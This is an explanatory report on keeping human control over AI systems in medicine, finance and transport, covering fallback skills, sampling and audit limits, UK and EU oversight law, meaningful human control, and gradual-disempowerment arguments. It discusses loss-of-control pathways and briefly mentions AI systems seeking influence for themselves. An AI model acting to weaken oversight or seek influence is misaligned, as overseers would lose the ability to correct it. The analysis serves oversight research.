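United Airlines also delayed flights because of an internal outage, but the air traffic failure on 13 November was the most disruptive. It made radar and communications unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control planes between airports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide from the afternoon until 8:15 pm. Over three days, the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

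NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports what FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress about the cause of the November ground stop. On 21 October, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's network, tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. The contractor tried again on 13 November. The technician didn't know that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, and he forced the installation through. This set off a flood of signals on the backup copper line, and the flood then spread across the network.

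Others describe the fault differently, though none of their accounts involves AI. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a misconfigured router and said that technicians at the site weren't adequately equipped to monitor for problems, according to Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). L3Harris blamed two incompatible types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router maker Juniper, said its device "did not fail", as Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies*. The transportation department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

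The controllers still had their skills, but they couldn't use them without reliable radar and radio. In 2014 a contractor set fire to a control centre near Chicago and put it out of action for 17 days. Controllers at neighbouring centres took over its airspace, which is much harder to arrange when 17 centres have problems at once.

L3Harris (2025) advertised the network as 99.99971% reliable. For a single connection, that would mean about a minute and a half of failure a year. But the FAA can't work out from an average how likely thousands of connections are to fail together.

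Backups can also fail when they are needed. In September 2025, a ground stop lasted about five hours at Dallas's two main airports after a data service from the phone company Frontier failed. The FAA said L3Harris hadn't made sure the backups worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*.

### Was AI to blame?

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on Fox News that AI was behind the failures, but this was a guess and not the result of an investigation. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* that Mullin got the idea from a technology contact he wouldn't name. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated".

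A more plausible theory is that AI tools are finding security flaws faster than organisations can safely fix them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. It also cites a Washington Sun report in which three unnamed sources said that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes temporarily overwhelmed their systems.

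Some people have since made the claim on the record. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the bank and NSA outages to botched patches. Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that on 24 November the bank's chief executive also blamed recent bank glitches on AI-related security patching. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes a similar explanation to US officials.

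This is fairly good evidence that patching contributed to some of the bank outages, but details are missing. Chase has only described a software bug. An FBI official traced the bug to a release the bank had installed the same day, which may or may not have contained security fixes. Warner called his assessment preliminary. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that neither the FAA nor the NSA had established AI-driven updates as a shared cause. The title of Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence.

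Even if the patching theory is right, AI's part was to find flaws faster than staff could test the repairs. No official finding describes an AI system running a service that failed, so the outages aren't evidence of whether people can take a task back from AI. Banks and airlines coped with the loss of a shared system with mixed success. Chase's processing returned to normal the same day. Other banks had delays only on transactions with Chase, so the problem spread less than it might have.

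The rush to patch is also a kind of lock-in, because a bank that went back to installing fixes slowly would leave known flaws open to attackers with their own AI tools. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the disruption is like closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is better than letting the bridge collapse. He expects the number of patches to fall once companies have fixed the underlying problems.

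### Companies that did go back

Organisations sometimes reverse automation quickly. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 job cuts it had announced after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The staff's union said calls were increasing and team leaders were having to answer phones. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, once said its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. It started recruiting people again in 2025, after its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service.

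In transport, General Motors closed Cruise's driverless taxi service altogether, and Waymo has taken its cars off freeways more than once.

These examples show that companies can give up automation, but they are all fairly easy cases. The Australian bank changed its mind before it had lost the staff. Klarna could train a new agent in weeks. When Cruise stopped, San Francisco still had buses, taxis and hundreds of thousands of people who could drive.

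In May 2024 a ransomware attack cut off Ascension, which ran about 140 US hospitals, from its electronic records for about a month. Staff went back to paper and kept treating patients, but care became slower and more dangerous. Some hospitals had to send ambulances elsewhere, and nurses described medication errors and near misses.

Regular practice can preserve a skill that people seldom use. Since 2019, US airlines have had to give pilots simulator training in flying by hand with unreliable speed readings and in recovering from a full stall. This training directly addresses what went wrong on Air France Flight 447.

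Other skills can disappear without anyone missing them. Few people want bank clerks to work out interest by hand again, because a cheap calculator can check the bank's software or replace it. But it isn't always obvious which skills are safe to lose. The US Naval Academy dropped its lessons in navigating by the stars when satellite navigation seemed good enough. It brought them back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam the satellite signals.

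### When a lost skill means lost control

Losing a skill weakens people's control over a machine if they need that skill to notice its mistakes or to keep an essential service running after they switch the machine off.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans to read each day, 500 of them urgent, and AI reads most of them. If the software failed, ten radiologists who can each read 60 scans a day without AI could cover all the urgent ones. Other scans would pile up, but patients would be reasonably safe for a while. If only six radiologists were left, they could read 360 scans a day, and 140 urgent ones would go unread.

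Now suppose the software develops a fault and misreads 2% of urgent scans, or ten a day. If the department has ten radiologists, the director can switch it off. If it has only six, leaving it on might be less dangerous, even though the off switch works and everyone knows the software is faulty. The hospital can still hire more radiologists or borrow them from elsewhere, so this isn't yet loss of control in the narrow sense. It would come closer if every hospital had made the same cuts and nobody was training new radiologists.

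People could still take driving back from machines with little disruption. Waymo's cars are a tiny share of US vehicles, so if a city banned them, most people would hardly notice. That would change if driverless cars made most trips and few young people learned to drive.

### What it takes to be able to go back

People don't have to be able to do everything the machine does. A bank that handles a million card payments a day would need about 4,200 clerks working eight-hour days to check them all at two minutes each. Its realistic fallback is simpler software, such as fixed rules with a low spending limit, and a small team for the payments those rules can't handle. The simpler software shouldn't depend on the same network or supplier as the main system, or one fault could disable both.

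People who have to take over when a machine fails need to practise without it, but doctors who practise on patients will miss some adenomas that AI would have helped them find. If AI raises adenoma detection from 36% to 44% of patients, a doctor finds adenomas in about eight fewer patients for every 100 examined unaided. Hospitals can avoid much of this harm by having doctors practise on recorded examinations with known results, much as pilots practise in simulators. The Polish study suggests hospitals should also measure how well doctors work unaided, since their unaided performance fell there despite frequent practice.

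A written fallback plan can still fail if any part of it isn't ready. Suppose a hospital's plan needs trained staff on duty, a working phone line, readable backup records, enough paper forms and an up-to-date contact list. If each has a 90% chance of being ready and the chances are independent, all five will be ready only about 59% of the time.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to have exit strategies for technology suppliers that support important functions. An exit strategy could still fail if the alternative supplier relies on the same underlying system, so a firm should try moving some real work to that supplier.

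A hospital could do the same on a small scale by switching off its scan-reading software for one quiet morning, with extra staff ready to help. It could count how many scans the radiologists read and how many planted test cases they got right. An airport's network operator could disconnect the main line overnight and see whether the backup carries the traffic. That test might have exposed the problem in Dallas before Frontier's service failed.

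## What can oversee a system when nobody checks each decision?

If nobody reads every scan, a hospital has to use its scan-reading software's overall record to learn whether the software has started to make more mistakes, and somebody needs the power to act on the findings. Switching the software off for a morning shows only whether the radiologists can manage without it.

System-level oversight combines several tools. The speeds in the table are rough and vary between sectors.

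| Tool | What it can catch | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope | Actions outside a stated list, place or amount | At once, if software enforces the limit |
| Staged release | Common faults, while few people are exposed | Weeks or months |
| Sampling | Common errors that a reviewer can recognise | At the next review, often monthly |
| Incident reports | Harm that somebody notices and connects to the system | Days to months after the harm |
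| Outside audit | False figures, missing records, neglected procedures | Often once a year |
| Revocable permit | Nothing by itself, but a regulator can use it to stop a known danger | The same day, once the regulator decides |
| Liability | Harm that a victim can prove | Often years |

Speed matters because the system keeps working until somebody stops it. Suppose it makes *v* decisions a day, a share *p* of them harmful, and people take *d* days to discover the fault and stop it. The number of harmful decisions is then:

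$$H = v\,p\,d$$

If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and the fault takes 30 days to find, the system will make 300 harmful decisions in that time. If the organisation can't find faults faster, it can get the same protection by slowing the system down. At 1,000 decisions a day, the same fault would lead to 30 harmful decisions.

### Limits and stages

A limit on scope works best when software can enforce it without judgement. A prescribing system can check a drug against a list of banned opioids. A limit to "patients with simple conditions" is much harder to enforce, because a system that is wrong about a patient's condition will also be wrong about whether the patient is within the limit. Similarly, Waymo can use a map to keep its cars off freeways, but a rule against entering closed lanes works only if the car detects that a lane is closed.

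Staged release limits the damage from faults that nobody foresaw. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes four stages for AI agents, from giving advice to acting alone within set policies. An agent would advance only after proving reliable, and logs would record its actions at every stage. The proposal is sensible, but the paper illustrates it with an email agent and doesn't test it.

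However careful the records, staging can't show how a system's unreviewed decisions would affect patients until the reviews stop. While doctors review every prescription renewal, as in the first phase of Utah's pilot, they stop some bad ones before a patient takes the pills. The records show how often the doctors disagreed with the system, but not what the stopped renewals would have done to patients.

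### What a sample can miss

Suppose a system handles *n* cases without causing harm. If its true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 250 cases without harm, the rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,000, it could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 harms in a million cases. Four of Utah's drug groups with 250 harm-free prescriptions each add up to 1,000 cases, but officials can use the 0.3% figure only if the drugs are about equally risky.

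Later samples can be just as uninformative. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a month with one error in 2,000, and reviewers check a random 5%. The chance that their 500 cases contain any error is:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^{500}\approx 0.22$$

The system makes about five errors a month, but the reviewers would find none in nearly four months out of five. If the error rate doubled, they would still find none in about 60% of months. At the original rate, they would have to check about 6,000 cases, a full year of samples, for a 95% chance of seeing even one error. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognised only 60%, their monthly chance of finding one would fall from 22% to about 14%.

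Reviewers can do much better if they know where errors are likely. Suppose four of the five monthly errors fall among 1,000 patients on blood thinners. If the reviewers check 400 of those patients and 100 of the other 9,000, both chosen at random, they have about an 87% chance of including an error, with no extra work. They still need to check the 100 because a new kind of error might appear among patients nobody was worried about.

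### Signals from outside the sample

To find rare harms, an organisation has to use information from all cases, including those reviewers never open. If patients and pharmacists report one in five of the example system's errors, they will make about one report a month, while the random sample finds an error about every four months. But reports don't give an error rate unless somebody also records the number of decisions, because ten complaints are alarming after 1,000 renewals but may be reassuring after a million. People also can't report errors they don't notice, such as a mistaken loan refusal that looks reasonable.

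Near misses help because they are more common than injuries. California acted on them when it barred Waymo from freeways.

Testers can also create rare situations. A certain dangerous drug combination might come up twice a year, but a tester can give a prescribing system 200 invented patients with that combination in an afternoon. If the system handles all 200 correctly, its failure rate on such patients is probably below 1.5%. However, testers can invent only the dangers they think of.

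An auditor can check whether a company's figures are true. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it verifies the key figures in companies' monthly reports, and state law requires it to audit them while an agreement is in force. Comparing a company's summary with its raw logs and with pharmacy records is much more useful than checking that it has a written safety policy.

### How Britain assigns responsibility for driverless cars

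Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* puts most of these tools into one law. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching it in case they need to intervene. Each authorisation must state where and in what circumstances the vehicle can do this. The safety principles must be designed to make cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the human average in Waymo's crash comparison.

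Every authorised vehicle must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, with general responsibility for keeping it up to standard. For journeys with nobody in charge inside the car, the government can also require a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems. A person at the wheel while the car drives itself is generally not guilty of an offence for how it drives. That should prevent some of the unfair blame that Elish describes.

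The government can suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected problem. A single traffic infraction is enough, and the suspension can take effect as soon as the company receives notice. Giving false safety information, or withholding information that the government has required, can lead to up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures somebody. Senior managers who knowingly go along with either offence can also be guilty.

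Under a separate 2018 law, injured people don't have to wait for a prosecution, because the car's insurer pays them and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Victims therefore avoid the delay of settling liability, but the manufacturer may still not pay for years.

Much of the scheme is not yet in force. The government aims to implement it fully in 2027, according to a guide by Carrilho. A permit route for driverless passenger services opened in May 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that it was still unused in September. The cars that Wayve runs on Uber in London have ordinary private-hire licences, so the law requires a human driver. Taxi-like services that use the new permits will also need local consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous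 transport in London?* (2026) includes road danger, congestion, accessibility and dealings with emergency services among the criteria.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's main rule on human oversight doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people in charge must be able to:

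- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button.

Article 14 requires people to confirm every result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must confirm each match, though police and border authorities may be exempt. A lender could therefore comply without having a loan officer approve each application, although EU data-protection law separately lets many people ask for human review of fully automated decisions.

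Article 14 requires a company to *enable* its staff to override the system, but its weakness is that it doesn't say what share of errors they should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, record keeping and accuracy among the Act's other requirements that help. The Act also has large gaps in areas where machines already operate alone. Its high-risk category for credit scoring excludes fraud detection, and it mostly leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-safety laws.

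None of this applies to lenders or hospitals yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply to uses such as credit assessment from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned according to the National Law Review, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

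Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that introduces a model in November 2027 would therefore have a reason to avoid redesigning it, even if a redesign would improve it.

### When is a person meaningfully in control?

A stop button and a responsible company don't guarantee that anybody controls what a car does. Campaigners against autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control", a phrase that Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace to a 2013 report by the group Article 36. In the best-known philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person can control a system from far away and long beforehand if the system meets two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

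**Tracking** means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to them. When a freeway lane is closed, the reason to stay out is that people may be working there. A driverless car tracks this reason if it would stay out whenever the lane was closed and use it if it were open, across a wide range of conditions, including ones engineers haven't tested. If it stops for upright cones but drives on after the wind has knocked them over, it is tracking cones rather than the workers' safety. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the similar example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

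**Tracing** means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who designed, operates or uses it. That same person must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Then nobody is in meaningful control, even if they all mean well.

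By this account, the Waymo cars failed the tracking condition when they drove into closed lanes in November, even though the company could take the whole fleet off the freeways. Tracing is harder to judge. Waymo's safety committees had the authority to restrict the cars and had used it before, so there were people who accepted responsibility. But the cars went back onto freeways after a repair that didn't solve the problem, and outsiders haven't seen the test results that would show whether the committees could have known that.

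Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can change the surroundings as well as the software, for example by giving automated vehicles their own lanes. Road crews could also send the cars electronic notice of closures, so that the cars don't have to rely on detecting cones.

Regulators would struggle to use the two conditions as a legal test. Tracking is a matter of degree, as *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains, and nobody has set a threshold. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of writing on health care, found no consistent set of conditions, although tracing and tracking came up often. Meeting both conditions also doesn't make a system good, since a lender that deliberately builds a model to reject women can meet them. The conditions are more useful for finding gaps in human control, because a regulator can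 ask a company to name the person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

### Can regulators keep up?

Regulators depend heavily on information from the companies they regulate. Cruise's first report to the federal regulator about its October 2023 crash left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The company later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. California's DMV said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency.

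The case also suggests getting information from more than one source as a partial answer. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government require police forces, local councils and Transport for London to report incidents, and investigators can search a company's premises with a warrant. But police reports won't reveal a fault that hasn't yet caused an incident. Regulators need the company's own logs to find such faults, and the threat of prison is a fairly strong deterrent to falsifying them.

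A shortage of staff is harder to solve. If Utah approved 40 more pilots and an official needed three days to check each monthly report, the reports alone would take 120 working days a month, enough to occupy about six full-time officials. Companies could pay for this through fees, and the British Act allows the government to base fees on its costs. Utah plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals. A regulator can refuse to approve more systems than it can supervise, but governments are often reluctant to do that. When the EU's authorities weren't ready, the EU postponed the rules and let companies go on selling the systems.

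Regulators also tend to learn about problems late. Powers to suspend a service on suspicion help, as do triggers fixed in advance, such as a permit condition that stops freeway trips after two closed-lane incidents in a month. Such a trigger will sometimes stop a safe service because of bad luck. That does little harm to a taxi company that can use other roads, but it would do more to a hospital that needs its scan-reading software. Learning late isn't good enough when errors are both severe and irreversible, so a person or an independent safeguard should check before the system acts.

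### How oversight decays

Effective oversight can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. Safety engineers study this with STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

In STAMP, a controller acts on a process through an actuator and receives information through a sensor. The controller decides what to do using a process model, meaning its beliefs about how the process works. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies this to AI systems run by human staff. The same parts exist when a regulator oversees a company that runs such a system. For Waymo in California, the DMV is the controller, Waymo's service is the process, the permit is the actuator, and incident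 reports are the sensor. The process model is what officials believe about the software.

Each part can deteriorate separately. The sensor gets worse if a company reviews fewer cases after a good year or stops recording near misses. The process model goes out of date when the company changes its software and officials still rely on tests of the old version. The controller can become unwilling to use a working actuator because a city has come to depend on the cars or powerful investors want them running. A controller can also be too slow, which is one reason the Bank of England has considered market-wide kill switches for faulty AI models.

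The paper also warns that regulators may relax rules after a period that was free of accidents only by luck. A system that causes a serious accident once every two years on average still has about a 61% chance of going a year without one, so one clean year is very weak evidence for loosening the rules.

Several of these weaknesses can build up unnoticed until one event exposes them together. Leveson therefore advises investigators to look beyond the event that set off an accident. At Knight Capital, repairing only the eighth server would have left the weak checks and alerts that let the accident happen.

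To catch decay earlier, the paper recommends regular audits of the controls and a formal review whenever the system changes. Expiry dates also help, because oversight often decays through inaction. Utah's agreements last at most 12 months, with up to two extensions of 12 months each. If officials don't review the evidence before an agreement expires, the company loses its exemption.

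## Could many small handovers add up to a loss of control?

Utah can check Doctronic, California can check Waymo and the Bank of England can check a lender. All of them might do this well and still miss a problem that arises only when many handovers happen together. The argument that small handovers could add up to a loss of control has four premises:

1. When an AI system succeeds at a limited task, people give it, or systems like it, wider autonomy.
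2. Wider autonomy weakens effective oversight.
3. People find it hard to restore oversight once it has weakened.
4. When this happens in many sectors, people can no longer steer the institutions they depend on.

The argument doesn't require any of the systems to be hostile, but it requires all four premises to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. So an argument made of plausible steps can be more likely wrong than right, although a 24% chance of losing control would still be alarming.

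### Where the argument comes from

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano started from the fact that machine learning is best at goals people can measure. A police force can train a system to lower the number of reported crimes, for example, which isn't the same as preventing crime. Christiano feared that as more of society ran on such measures, the figures would look good while human reasoning had less and less influence on society's direction. The essay also describes systems that seek influence for themselves and fail together during a crisis such as a war or cyberattack, but the argument that small handovers add up depends only on the part about measurement.

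Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes how competition could lead to a loss of control. In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that automate more outcompete the rest. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other. By the time people realise that these companies are using up resources humans need to live, society depends on the companies too much to stop them. Repairing one company's software wouldn't help, because a less careful rival would take that company's customers.

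*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a different mechanism. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A company that needs its staff has to take a strike seriously. If AI does the work, the staff still have the right to strike, but they lose most of their bargaining power. The effects can also spread to government, since a company that no longer needs many workers could spend its profits on lobbying against laws that protect them.

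*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes this kind of gradual loss of control from a sudden takeover by a single AI. Gradual loss is unintentional and involves many agents, whose small effects can combine into a disproportionately large one. It is hard to prevent at the source because it starts with AI that is good at many tasks, which most people want.

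### Does success bring wider autonomy?

A small handover sometimes leads to a larger one. Waymo expanded from city streets to freeways, and Utah moved from prescription renewals to first prescriptions before its first pilot had left phase one. But the eye-screening software that the FDA authorised in 2018 still does one narrow job, and banks have let software refuse card payments for decades without letting it manage customers' savings.

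Each extension of AI autonomy is a separate decision, and people can refuse it. The prediction that they will keep agreeing because they agreed once is a slippery-slope argument, which is weak unless it explains how one agreement leads to the next. Driverless taxis may arrive before wider autonomy without making it more likely.

There are, however, plausible ways for small handovers to add up. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh described several in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), and at least three could apply here. One decision can make the next cheaper, as when Waymo enters a new city with software it has already paid for. A decision can also change attitudes, because officials may assume that a program is acceptable if another state already runs it. Finally, people tend to accept a change made in small steps, even if they would have rejected it all at once.

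Companies can also resubmit a proposal each year after a regulator refuses it. If the regulator has an 80% chance of refusing each time, the chance that it refuses ten times in a row is only about 11%.

But approvals can be withdrawn. A single crash in San Francisco led to the end of Cruise's driverless service, and California stopped Waymo from using freeways about a year after passengers first rode on them. Success tends to bring wider autonomy, but a visible failure can quickly reverse this. The tendency is therefore more worrying where failures are hard to see, as with mistaken loan refusals.

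### Does wider autonomy weaken oversight?

People can gain control over an outcome by giving up control over a task. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a programmer who gets worse at writing code alone but can produce better code with an AI assistant. They don't consider this a problem, because many technologies take over one task and leave people better able to achieve their larger goals. In the Swedish mammogram trial, radiologists using AI did far fewer readings but found more cancers, so the women in that group had, if anything, more control over their health.

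Buijsman and colleagues worry more about people handing over judgement, because somebody still has to notice when the system is wrong. They cite a 2023 study by Wessel in which financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work without it. They also cite research finding that doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on decision support. A less confident doctor is probably less likely to overrule a mistake. Some of this evidence is self-reported, but it fits the experiments on automation bias.

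Christiano's point about measurement applies here too. The Swedish researchers counted cancers, which patients care about. If they had counted only the readings the software saved, a much worse product could have looked just as successful.

Wider autonomy doesn't have to weaken oversight if organisations spend some of what they save on checking the right things, but competition discourages them from doing so. If checks add $10 to the cost of a loan application, a lender that skips them can charge $10 less, and its customers can't tell that the checks are missing. The premise that wider autonomy weakens oversight is therefore most convincing where nobody requires every competitor to pay for the checks.

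### Is lost oversight hard to restore?

Whether many small handovers could add up to a loss of control depends on the sector. Driverless taxis are still easy to replace, but radiologists aren't. A stock exchange can pause trading in seconds but couldn't return to human traders without becoming much slower.

Chin offers the Flash Crash of 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because firms spent years automating their trading before the market collapsed within minutes. The crash does show that a weakness can build up unnoticed. But regulators responded with automatic trading pauses, which restored some oversight while investors went on trading by computer. People can therefore sometimes regain control even when they can't reverse a handover.

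An example Chin uses for environmental risk may be a better comparison. For decades, people bought refrigerators and air conditioners that contained chemicals called CFCs. Each purchase was well meant and did no noticeable harm by itself, but together they caused a global problem by damaging the ozone layer. Scientists warned of this in 1974, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals. Reversing course was easier because fairly few companies made CFCs and they could develop substitutes.

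### How handovers could add up

Suppose ten hospitals each have 100 urgent scans a day and all use the same scan-reading software. A hospital that has kept its radiologists can read its own urgent scans by hand if the software fails, plus 20 for its neighbours. A hospital that has let its radiologists go can't read any. If *k* hospitals have let theirs go and the software fails everywhere, the number of urgent scans left unread each day is:

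$$U = \max\bigl(0,\; 100k - 20(10-k)\bigr)$$

With one such hospital, the other nine can easily cover its 100 scans. With two, 40 scans go unread, and with five, 400 do. Every hospital saves the same amount of money, but the first does no harm, while each one after the second adds 120 unread scans. A regulator who judged every hospital by the first one's results would approve all ten.

The example shows how sensible decisions can add up within one sector, but the cumulative argument is the much broader claim that people will lose the ability to steer whole institutions.

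One objection is that people have always depended on institutions they can't check. Most patients can't judge their surgeon's technique, and most savers can't explain how a central bank sets interest rates. Chin and colleagues mention an argument that people never had control and so can't lose it.

Kulveit and colleagues' account suggests the reply that existing institutions consist of people who can refuse. Suppose a lender secretly orders its 100 loan officers to reject women, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. If the lender can give the order to two software engineers instead, the chance falls to about 10%. Automation removes potential whistleblowers, but it can also make misconduct easier to prove if somebody outside the company has access, because software can leave records that are easier for an auditor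 to test than a loan officer's private prejudice.

The claim about workers' bargaining power is much harder to test in medicine, finance and transport. In the pathway Chin draws from *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI displaces so many workers that people can't afford basic necessities. That would take far more than automating scan reading, fraud detection and taxi driving. Even then, people without jobs could still vote, and governments could tax the companies that replaced them.

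A government that gets most of its money from a few AI companies might pay less attention to everyone else. Oil-rich countries are a partial precedent, since several of their governments are barely accountable to the public. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so this outcome isn't inevitable. The premise about institutions is still the least tested part of the argument.

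### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the main rival view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change society roughly as electricity did, over decades and under human control. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to reorganise their buildings and the way they worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to improve faster than organisations can put them to use. They expect adoption to be especially slow in fields where mistakes have serious consequences and regulators demand evidence.

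Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A very capable system gains power only if people connect it to something important, and those people can attach conditions. The two think that ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdowns can keep such systems under control, and that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. They still take risks such as inequality and concentrated power seriously.

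Adoption in these sectors in 2026 has fit their view well. Models became much more capable, but Doctronic's software still needed a doctor's approval in the middle of the year, and only about 2% of the UK financial firms surveyed gave AI agents a high degree of autonomy. Waymo's fleet grew quickly, by half between February and November, but even at that rate it would need about 12 more years to reach 1% of US vehicles.

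But adoption isn't always slow where the stakes are high. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using a sepsis alert from the records company Epic when Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it independently at the University of Michigan. The alert missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It only advised doctors, so hospitals may have seen little need for caution. Rules can also become weaker or arrive late. The EU, for example, postponed its requirements for high-risk AI.

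The record on ordinary methods of control is mixed. California's freeway ban on Waymo is an example of the system working as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But the ban followed a failed repair, and the state could act easily partly because hardly anyone depended on freeway taxis. One year of evidence can't show whether regulators would act as readily after 20 years of growing dependence. AI agents that staff can start using without a regulator's approval are also a harder test of these methods than taxis or medical devices.

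The two views are less opposed than they first appear, because AI could remain normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still become very hard to do without. Cars are a normal technology, and governments have kept the legal power to restrict them. But a century of separate decisions about roads, shops and housing has left many Americans unable to get to work without a car.

### What can people no longer do?

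*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge such dependence. It starts with what people want to achieve instead of what AI does, and lists four things that anyone needs to be in control. The questions and examples below apply these to medicine, finance and transport.

| Needed for control | Question to ask | Example of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | Can people still decide what the system is for? | A lender wants to approve more first-time buyers, but only its supplier can change the software's target |
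| A working control loop | Can people see what is happening, decide what to do and act in time? | A hospital learns of missed cancers a year after the software began to miss them |
| Enough means to deal with disturbances, which they call requisite variety | Can people cope when something gets in the way? | A city can suspend its driverless taxis but has no buses to replace them |
| Goals that fit together | Do the parts of the system work toward the same end? | One department cuts radiologists' hours while another promises patients faster results |

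Control also exists at different levels, and losing it at a lower level doesn't have to mean losing it at a higher one. A Waymo passenger can't steer the car but can usually still get to work, and the state can still decide whether the cars may operate. The cumulative argument fails if people give up only small tasks and can still achieve the goals those tasks served. It succeeds if the losses spread to higher levels, for instance if a state can no longer suspend the cars because too many people would be stranded.

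On this view, people could keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling every AI system. They could also lose control even with a working off switch for every system, if they couldn't get food, money or medical care after using those switches.

The definition has a weakness, because people may adjust their goals to what they can get. If patients stop expecting to see a doctor, not seeing one may no longer look like a loss of control. Chin and colleagues partly allow for this by counting it as a failure when people give up on goals or replace useful ones with unproductive ones. But somebody has to decide which changes of goal are a loss, and people will disagree. Many patients, for example, may prefer software that answers at midnight to a doctor with a three-week waiting list.

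### What 272 experts expect

The best recent survey of expert opinion gives some support to the argument that small handovers add up. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

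One of the risks was loss of human agency and autonomy. This happens when people delegate key decisions to AI, or when AI makes decisions that reduce human control, and people may then feel disempowered or become less able to shape their own lives. Experts estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about, and 127 of the 272 claimed expertise in this one.

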